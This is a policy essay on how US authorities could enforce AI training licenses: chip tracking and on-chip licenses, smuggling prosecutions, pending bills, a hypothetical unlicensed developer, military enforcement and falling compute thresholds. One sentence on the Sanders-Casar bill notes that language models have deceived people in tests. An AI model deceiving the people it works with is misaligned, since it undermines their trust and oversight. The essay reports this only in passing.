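An on-chip control is a mechanism in an AI chip that reports or limits what the chip computes. Engineers have made the most progress on a simpler task, locating the chip. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server at a known location sends the chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Repeating the test from several servers can narrow the area.

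Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines such delays with other readings from the chip to estimate its location. On November 30, 2026, the company made the software compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", firms that specialize in renting out AI chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the server reads data from the chip without changing anything and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The two newest generations of chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, so it isn't clear how much the company, or a government pressuring it, could see.

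According to TechRadar, the software covers more than 100,000 chips, over three times the number in the example. But Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that "millions of controlled GPUs" were in use at businesses, homes and schools. (GPUs are the chips that most developers train on.) The covered chips are a small part of the total, and a rule that tracked every controlled GPU would extend to GPUs in people's homes.

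Congress may soon require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act, which would cover those chips, is also among the measures cleared for the defense bill, though it is not yet law. A House committee passed a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version required neither tracking technology nor a remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chipmakers would have to report credible signs of diversion to the government. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) later reported that inspections, company statements or signals from the chip could satisfy the bill.

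The industry and the sponsors disagree about whether tracking works. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that they could meet them. His account is secondhand and he has an interest in it, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it more believable. Neither his account nor Nvidia's decision shows that tracking would work on a chip whose owner wanted to defeat it.

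Knowing where a chip is would not help much against a developer who trains without a license at a known address. For that, researchers have proposed chips that stop working without permission. In these designs a "license" is a small digital file and should not be confused with the legal permit. The system would work in four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and the means to check a regulator's digital signature.
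2. The regulator signs a file that allows one particular chip a set amount of computing, such as 90 days' worth.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts its own work.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new file.

The regulator would learn little from chip license renewals, perhaps only who had requested them and for which chips. But it would gain a lot of control. It could refuse renewals and so shut down a data center, along with any hospital or bank that depended on it, without sending anybody to the site. A thief who stole the signing key could do similar damage. Sastry and colleagues list "multiparty control", which requires several parties to agree before a risky run goes ahead. Requiring several officials to agree before refusing a renewal could protect owners in the same way.

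A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to check the computation itself against agreed rules, such as a limit on the total operations in a training run. The processor could certify to an outsider that the developer had kept to the limit, without revealing the code, the data or the model. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could change the rules without replacing the chip. This would make it easier to adapt the rules as technology changes, but it would also let a government broaden a narrow safety check with a software update. A statute would have to specify which rules the processor may enforce and who may change them.

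None of this is ready for use. The UN board reports that experts disagree about whether such hardware could verify compliance between rival states, with views ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A domestic regulator has an easier task, since it can also send inspectors, but it would still have to wait for the new chips to replace the old ones. The board also describes simpler devices that operators could add to existing chips to record power use and communication between chips over time. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so these records might help distinguish training from other work, though the devices could not certify what the chips were computing.

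### What chip smuggling shows about detection

The American export controls are the closest existing test of these methods, because officials have spent years trying to track the same chips. Most estimates of smuggling are in dollars. In a case they call Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors allege an attempt to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. At the assumed price of $40,000 per chip, that is about 4,000 chips, an eighth of what the example requires. Savov reported in December 2025 that the owner of a Houston company had pleaded guilty and that the authorities had detained two other men.

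Some alleged schemes are much larger. Prosecutors have accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to the Russian-language *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026). If the accusation is true, those servers would have held about as many chips as the example needs, even at twice the price I assumed.

The government has charged 17 defendants across six investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Investigators can find some large diversions, but prosecutions include only discovered cases, so they can't show what share goes unnoticed.

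The most closely watched case, that of Megaspeed, has produced no announced charges. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Bloomberg report that the company had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia by December 2025. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed. Buying chips is legal, but an October 2025 investigation claimed that the company had helped move about $2 billion worth into China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Nvidia said its own review found no evidence of diversion.

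Officials used several of these methods in the Megaspeed case. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened its inquiry in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Yet Tom's Hardware cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings.

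If the allegations are true, sales records and a site visit did not stop the shipments. If they are false, those methods have not cleared the company in about two years, long enough for a developer to finish eight 90-day training runs. A licensing agency could act sooner because it would not need the proof required for a criminal conviction, but it would have to be far faster than this.

The case also involves computing that may not have required smuggling. Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips rented in data centers outside China. It was unclear until November 2026 whether the export rules covered such rentals. Even perfect location tracking would not have revealed this training, because the chips were where their owners said they were.

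A domestic regulator would have some advantages over export officials, because it could demand records directly from American companies without help from a foreign police force. But a chip in Ohio is legal, and only its use could break a licensing law, so the regulator would have to detect how the chip was used. Export officials have had little practice at this because the mere presence of a banned chip in China is evidence of a violation.

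### Which methods would be mass surveillance?

In mass surveillance, the government watches large numbers of people it has no reason to suspect. The table assumes the regulator is looking only for training runs of about 10²⁶ operations.

| Method | Intrusion | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Low: reveals companies' purchases | In use for some exports |
| Chip registry | Low to moderate: follows chips from owner to owner | Proposed |
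| Power use and satellite images | Low: reveals the location and size of data centers | Images available; Malaysia plans disclosure of power use |
| Know-your-customer checks | Moderate: reveals who rents large clusters | In use for exports; proposed for training runs |
| Whistleblowers | Low for the public, high for the company concerned | Some state protections; federal rewards for chip cases proposed |
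| Inspections | High, but at few sites | In use for exports |
| Location tracking | Moderate: follows each covered chip | In use on over 100,000 chips |
| Time-limited cryptographic licenses | Little information, but great control | Research |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Depends on the rules and who can change them | Research |

At this scale, sales records, power data, customer checks and inspections concern companies that own or rent a billion dollars' worth of hardware. Such companies already accept tax audits and safety inspections, so Thierer's term "Orwellian" does not fit these methods. It does not fit whistleblowing either, though employers may find whistleblowing unpleasant.

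Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about ever closer monitoring of cloud customers would apply to know-your-customer checks if the threshold fell. A 90-day training run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 320 chips, which a university or a small company might rent, and a run of 10²² needs three or four. If better algorithms or training across many sites forced a regulator to lower the threshold that far, it would collect information about many people who had done nothing wrong.

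Howard's fear that the state would police personal computers applies only to location tracking, registries or on-chip controls that cover consumer hardware. No current licensing bill requires this, and the Chip Security Act concerns advanced chips sent abroad. Time-limited cryptographic licenses pose a different danger, because an official who controlled the renewals could disable a company's chips without monitoring what they were used for.

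## What an unlicensed developer would face

Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary company in Ohio, rents 32,000 chips and spends 90 days using just over 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It doesn't ask anyone for permission. On day 45, one of its engineers calls the government.

As of December 2026, that call would probably have no effect. No federal law makes the training illegal, and the state laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. An official could ask whether Larkfield had published the required documents, but would need a new statute or a very creative interpretation of an existing one to stop the run.

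### Would the training itself be illegal?

Five proposals from members of Congress would give officials more to work with, but they forbid different things.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Who is covered | Inspection powers | Penalties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Building or selling advanced AI, once a pause ends; superintelligence stays banned | Developers of systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations | Access to systems, staff and facilities | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced September 2026 |
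| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Releasing an advanced model | Developers of advanced models | Schiff has called for independent monitors inside companies | Government can block the model | Introduced December 3, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (three House members) | Government tests come before internal or outside use | Developers of advanced models | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block the model and limit the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
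| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Release is legal only for developers in a federal testing program | Developers of systems trained on more than 10²⁶ operations | Code, data and weights on request | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025, not enacted |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Operating as an AI company; releasing a high-risk system | Any "AI company", a term it leaves undefined | Government testing; inspectors can order a shutdown | Civil penalties; perjury for false safety certificates | Framework, not yet a bill |

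Only the Sanders-Casar bill and Jayapal's charters would make Larkfield's training run illegal in itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the Sanders-Casar bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. After the pause, any company that built or sold such a system would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The 10²⁵ threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Larkfield would cross it on about the ninth day of its run, and a company with only 3,200 such chips could cross it in 90 days.

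The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so in the meantime Larkfield would have no permit to apply for. Tying the pause to staffing is a weakness even if one wants a pause, because a president could prolong it by leaving jobs unfilled, either deliberately or as an unintended result of disliking the department.

The bill also bans what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as a model's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Developers often can't tell before training whether a model will have these abilities. Language models have deceived people in tests, so a loose definition of deception could cover models that companies already sell.

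The sponsors narrowed their description of superintelligence. The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3 defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of their September 23 press release, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. One could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the earlier definition, because they match people at a broad range of tasks.

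Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Larkfield could train its model without permission, but it would break the law by staying out of the Energy Department's testing program. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), counts anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system for commercial use as a covered developer. Covered developers would have to take part and supply materials on request. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence altogether, but its objection doesn't depend on that aim, because the department can't request Larkfield's code if it doesn't know Larkfield exists.

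Under the SAFE AI Act draft, Larkfield would be in violation a little later, when it began using the finished model internally without a government test. The draft's limits on capability growth could also make training unlawful if a new model went too far beyond the last one. Under the MONITOR Act, Larkfield would be in violation only if it released the model without approval.

Schiff has asked for more than a check at release. His September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called for legislation to require independent monitors within all AI companies. In October he said that monitors should make sure frontier models are "developing safely", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Such a monitor could see a training run long before release, although a company hiding from the government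 would not have let one in.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders-Casar bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Milder bills have moved slowly too. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

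### The information request

After the engineer's call, officials would probably begin with a letter asking what the 32,000 chips are used for. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy ask for Larkfield's code, training data, weights and training details. A separate group of senators, led by Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, has discussed letting the commerce secretary ask a developer to prove that it is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. Such a request would intrude less than a demand for weights, but it would leave a lot of room to argue about what "reasonable" means.

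The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the U.S. president require information from industry for national defense, and President Biden used it in a 2023 order to collect reports on large training runs. The European Union has gone further in practice. Forkast reports that European officials have used Article 91 of the EU AI Act to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies.

A request is an easy first step, and if Larkfield were only running a weather model, its reply could end the matter. But a request also warns a guilty company, and Larkfield could copy the half-trained model to another building before answering.

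### The inspection

An inspector who visited Larkfield would want access to the usage logs, the staff and perhaps the model. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would make companies building advanced AI give regulators "full access to their systems, staff and facilities". The sponsors' one-page summary says only that the agency will "monitor frontier AI systems at all stages of the lifecycle". It does not limit an inspection to the suspected violation. If the Scripps account is right, regulators would have much more access than they need to establish how many operations a run used.

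Thune's group has also discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products. The SAFE AI draft would place evaluators inside companies. Both arrangements suit known developers that cooperate. For a company like Larkfield, a regulator needs the power to enter on suspicion, which a bill that places permanent evaluators at OpenAI does not automatically grant.

Senator Mark Warner's more limited Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before its release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the provider would have to supply the weights and the software needed to run the model, but would not need approval or have to fix whatever the agency found. Larkfield could finish its training before this duty applied.

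### The stop order

By now the run might be on day 60. Developers normally save copies of a model at intervals during training, so stopping the run would leave Larkfield with a usable but weaker model. An order issued on day 91 would have to cover a finished model.

The Sanders-Casar bill would make the training run unlawful as soon as it passed the threshold, and the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Jayapal's framework would allow the fastest shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would require companies to maintain an emergency shutdown capability that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

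The nearest existing example is the June 2026 export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend two models. That order restricted who could access the models, but it did not restrict training. A similar order might cause trouble for Larkfield if foreign citizens worked on the project, but an all-American team could probably continue.

### The fine

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of a violation. If Larkfield stayed out of the program for its whole 90-day run, it would owe at least $90 million. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $173 million, so the minimum fine would raise the total by roughly half. That would hurt a start-up, but a company that expected billions of dollars from being first might treat it as an expense. A court could also set a higher fine.

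Warner's fine would start at $100,000 a day. It would apply only while a provider kept a model on the market without the guidance from the agency's testing, so a company that never released its model would not owe this fine. Before the fine applied, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to comply.

Daily fines are useful because they grow until the company complies, but they can be unfair during a genuine dispute. Suppose Larkfield honestly believes that its run falls under the threshold because it doesn't count the computing another model used to write the training data. It would owe another $1 million or more for every day it spent arguing. A statute could suspend the fines while a judge decides, at least if the company pauses the disputed work.

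### The court injunction

A government can limit its officials' power by requiring them to ask a judge for a stop order, as Anthropic's draft bill would. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the Commerce Department would have to go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and that the danger would have to be "foreseeable and imminent".

This would protect Larkfield very well but the public only a little. The department would have to show that a half-trained model was about to cause a disaster, and on day 60 nobody may know what the model can do. The draft does not require a license, so training without permission would not count against Larkfield.

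Thune's group has discussed the opposite order. According to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the negotiators aimed to let the government block a release and let the company then challenge the decision in court. That system would keep a blocked model off the market during the court case even if it is safe, while Anthropic's may leave a dangerous model on the market. Legislators who chose Anthropic's version could reduce that danger by letting a judge grant a short emergency order the same day.

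An injunction also carries a penalty that an agency's letter does not. If Larkfield's executives ignore the injunction, the judge can hold them in contempt and fine or jail them until they obey.

### Losing the chips

Larkfield rents its chips, so the simplest way to end the run is to have the cloud provider close the account. That takes hours, and no one has to enter a building. A company that owns its chips is harder to stop, because officials must seize the hardware, disable it or cut off the power.

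No current law requires an American provider to refuse a domestic customer who lacks an AI license, because no such license exists. The November export rule on remote access targets companies from China and other restricted countries. A licensing statute could extend the duty to cover everyone who rents a very large cluster, as the UN's scientific advisers suggested. It should specify which services the provider must cut. Larkfield may use the same account for its payroll or for a hospital's medical records, and closing the whole account would go beyond what the danger requires.

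The Sanders-Casar bill would cover AI models as well as hardware. Scripps News reports that offending companies could have to surrender their technology to the federal government for destruction. This would be effective if a company's only copy of a model were in one data center, but officials can't prove that nobody has kept another copy.

### Prosecution

According to the sponsors' summary, anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent the pauses and prohibitions" in the Sanders-Casar bill could get up to 20 years in prison. On that wording, Larkfield's managers could go to prison for training an advanced model during the pause, even one nowhere near superintelligence. Scripps News describes the penalty more narrowly, as one for executives or "rogue actors" who violate the ban, while the Los Angeles Times says it would apply "in some cases". After the pause, the offense would be building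 without a charter, but the summary does not say whether this carries the same sentence. Neither the summary nor the press release mentions barring offenders from the industry.

The sponsors say the 20-year penalty resembles those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, someone who willfully breaks export rules, for example by smuggling AI chips, can already get 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Applying a sentence of that length to running a computation domestically, on chips the company legally rented, would be new.

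The idea of criminal penalties is not new either. *RTFB*, Zvi's commentary on a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, lists civil and criminal liability alongside hardware monitoring and emergency powers. A criminal law would have to define who counts as an offender. If it covers engineers as well as executives, the engineer who called the government on day 45 has confessed to a serious crime. Congress would have to protect people who report early, or lose one of the best ways to find out what a cluster is doing.

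Larkfield itself could face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors' summary does not define the phrase, which usually means a forced dissolution that permanently ends a business. Scripps News says that companies could lose their charters, but this would not affect a developer that never had one. Jayapal's framework has a similar gap. Executives of chartered companies would sign safety certificates every quarter under penalty of perjury, but Larkfield's executives would not face that penalty because they would have signed nothing.

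Dissolution would also harm employees, customers and shareholders who knew nothing about the run. Instead, a court could remove the managers, take the profits and supervise the company for several years. I can think of few cases involving a single illegal training run in which those measures would fail and dissolution would work. Dissolution is easier to justify when a company hides a second run after a court has stopped the first.

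### Developers abroad

Suppose Larkfield's founders hear about the Sanders-Casar bill and move to a country with no such law. American inspectors can't enter their new data center, and an American judge can't jail them unless they come back or another country extradites them.

Export controls would work best before the move. The United States can refuse a license for the chips, and under the November rule it can sometimes stop a foreign data center from renting them out. Once the chips have arrived, it can do little more than withhold spare parts, software and replacements. The June order to Anthropic shows that export rules can also cover access to a model, but Larkfield's new model would be trained abroad by people who did not intend to apply for a U.S. license.

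Sanctions would add financial pressure. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Banks in other countries often avoid sanctioned companies too. Sanctions could ruin a start-up that needs American investors and cloud services. But the most worrying developer may be a laboratory that a foreign government funds and protects, and sanctions would matter far less to it.

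Both tools are also easy to use for other purposes. A government can restrict chips to slow a dangerous project or to protect its own companies from competition, and the order may look the same either way.

Under a treaty, member governments could agree to forbid training runs above some limit, inspect large data centers and prosecute violators in their own territory, so Larkfield's founders would face a local version of the law they had fled. Roll Call reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also lists export controls and coordination with allies. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

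Their objection is reasonable, because if a foreign laboratory continued the work, American companies would lose their lead and the pause would remove little of the danger. But other governments have little reason to accept a limit that the United States refuses for itself, so a domestic rule could make an international agreement easier to reach. In September, though, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race that America was winning, according to Roll Call.

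Even a successful treaty binds only the countries that join it. Members could cut off trade with a government that stayed out, or offer it money and access to safe models. If that government still trained a model that members considered a threat to everyone alive, they would have to choose between tolerating this and using force.

### Yudkowsky and the rogue data center

In a 2023 essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under conditions like those in 2023, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Under his proposal, states would shut down large clusters, track every AI chip sold and lower the limit on training compute as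 algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The main objection is that a strike could start the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A country with a data center that size may well have nuclear weapons or an ally that does. A war would certainly kill people, whereas the danger from the model is a prediction that many AI researchers reject. Some critics also accused Yudkowsky of encouraging violence against people who work on AI.

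Yudkowsky replied that he was asking for a treaty enforced by governments, not for attacks by individuals, and that he had not called for anyone to use nuclear weapons first. He had written in the essay that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs, because he believed a completed run would leave no survivors. A defender can add that a known rule would rarely need enforcing, since a government could avoid the strike by not building the cluster.

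The answer to the charge of inciting violence is convincing, because every law rests on a state's willingness to use force. The answer about escalation depends on how large the risks are. Suppose that a strike has a 5 percent chance of causing a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, an expected loss of 100 million lives. If the strike removes the danger completely, it saves lives on average when the training run has more than a 1.25 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. If the country rebuilds in secret and the strike removes only a tenth of the danger, that threshold rises to 12.5 percent. Yudkowsky's estimate is far above both thresholds, so his conclusion follows from his premise, but the strike would be indefensible for someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand.

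Those figures also apply only if the attackers have identified the right building. From outside, a forbidden training run can look just like legal computing, and outsiders understand least about the data centers of the government most likely to refuse inspectors. An official who wrongly sends Larkfield a stop order can withdraw it the next morning and pay for the lost time.

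## Whether enforcement could stay limited to large developers

A rule that covers Larkfield, with its 32,000 rented chips, can exempt nearly everyone else, because very few organizations can assemble that much hardware. Supporters of licensing rely on this when they promise that a compute threshold would affect only a handful of companies. Critics such as Howard, and Narayanan and Kapoor, expect the threshold to fall until it reaches universities, small firms and eventually people at home. Much of this disagreement is about a factual question, which is how quickly the amount of computing needed to build a dangerous model is declining.

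### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. They improve the design of the network, clean up the training data, or use a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run that takes 900 chips this year would take 300 next year and 100 the year after.

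In a widely cited 2024 study of 231 language models, Anson Ho and others estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets a factor of about 3.5, starting instead from METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete.

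Ho later got a higher number with colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then looked at families of models that one company had trained by the same recipe at different sizes, which showed how much extra compute raises the score when nothing else changes. The score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the best models, it also rose by 0.297 a year for reasons that compute could not explain. The yearly decline in the compute requirement is therefore

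exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the 0.168, which is an average over just three families of Meta's Llama models. Using one family alone would give a rate of 4, and using another would give 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, measures "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. This is closer to what a regulator needs to know, since the worry is that other people will copy a dangerous model cheaply. The median measured trend is a 16-fold fall per year. The paper's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

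These intervals are wide partly because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, and because models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He concedes that his earlier work wrongly treated every laboratory's methods as equally good, and that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. But the published estimates mostly leave out gains from later stages of training, where companies have recently put much of their effort.

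### From 32,000 chips to eight

If r is the yearly rate of decline, the number of chips needed after t years is

32,000 ÷ rᵗ

The table applies this to the run of 10²⁶ operations, keeping its length at 90 days and the price at $40,000 per chip.

| Yearly decline | Operations after three years | Chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | $47 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | $6 million |
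| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² | 8 | $300,000 |

A well-funded start-up could buy 1,200 chips, a university could buy 150, and eight fit in one server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, so the true costs would be even lower.

This extrapolation assumes that one rate holds for three years and applies equally to large and small runs. At a rate of 2, the low end of both Epoch AI's and MIRI's intervals, the developer would still need 4,000 chips. At Epoch AI's upper figure of 50, the formula gives a quarter of a chip, which mainly reflects how uncertain the upper end is.

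The table also doesn't establish that the original model is dangerous. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is harmless, nobody needs to worry that a university can copy it. The critics' prediction holds only if a model is dangerous when only large companies can build it and is still dangerous three years later, when many others can.

### What a regulator could do

Suppose such a model exists and can help a novice make a biological weapon, and that 150 chips are now enough to reproduce it. A regulator that kept the old threshold would not intrude on any more developers, but any organization with a few million dollars could build the model legally and without being monitored. The FRONTIER Act would leave officials in this position because they could raise its threshold but never lower it.

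A lower threshold would cover the model again, along with many harmless ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit when algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts meet regularly to revise the limit, using a broad set of capability tests. They would adjust it when a model matched an earlier one's scores with less compute. Because such tests are imprecise, they would add a substantial safety margin, which would bring even more people under the rules. The paper would also let regulators act quickly, as the European Commission can when it updates the EU's compute threshold without a full vote of Parliament. That speed would let an agency extend its own reach, as would Winter and Bullock's flexible definition of a frontier model.

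Detection also gets harder. Officials can find a 45-megawatt data center, but 150 chips draw about 210 kilowatts, roughly what a supermarket might use. Spreading training across many sites would make it harder still, because no single site would have to draw a conspicuous amount of power.

A government could instead try to stop the decline by restricting the research that causes it. That would affect fewer people than monitoring every small cluster, but it would control what those people may study and publish.

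Or it could accept that the model will spread and prepare for attacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, though preparation works better against hacking than against a new disease. A threshold would then be useful even if it eventually failed, because it would give hospitals and software companies time to strengthen their defenses.

### The Closing Window

In *The Closing Window*, an August paper, MIRI researcher Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. He accepts much of the critics' prediction, agreeing that if algorithms keep improving, control based on compute will probably become infeasible at some point, for example when one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Howard would take this as a reason not to start such control, but Barnett takes it as a reason to act before then.

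He uses "restraint" to mean a system in which states would forbid training above a compute threshold, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory to those centers. They would also restrict research that undermines the threshold and let other countries check their compliance. People could keep using existing models.

Barnett emphasizes training so heavily because a model is much harder to control once it exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. To stop people from using a dangerous model that had already spread, a government would have to monitor even small clusters. A failed training rule could therefore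 lead to much wider surveillance than the rule itself required.

He examines 15 developments that could end a government's ability to impose this system. They include chip smuggling, lobbying by AI companies and a war between the United States and China. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, among them continued algorithmic progress and the public release of a dangerous model. He thinks four current trends could close the window if they continue:

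- AI chips are spreading to more countries and owners.
- Researchers are getting better at distributed training.
- AI companies are racing to automate AI research.
- Their models are becoming more capable, and nobody can verifiably delete a dangerous one.

The paper finds no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a model is trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. This is reasonable if early action has few downsides, but the paper gives no probabilities or dates, and the same uncertainty could justify action in almost any year.

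He describes his recommendations as having relatively small costs today. That is true of most of them, including better reporting by developers and research into chip monitoring. But he also suggests that governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers toward renting from cloud companies. That would affect universities and small firms years before anyone trained a dangerous model in a small cluster. They could still do their work, but on rented machines and under whatever customer checks the government required.

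Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same machinery as halting it. If he is right, a licensing agency that wanted to be nearly certain of catching every violation would need most of that machinery. He concedes that the machinery matters less to governments that can accept less certainty, for example because they rely on lawsuits or companies' reports.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

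The system Barnett describes comes from a draft treaty that he wrote with three MIRI colleagues. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their limits are far below the thresholds in American bills:

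| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs prior approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

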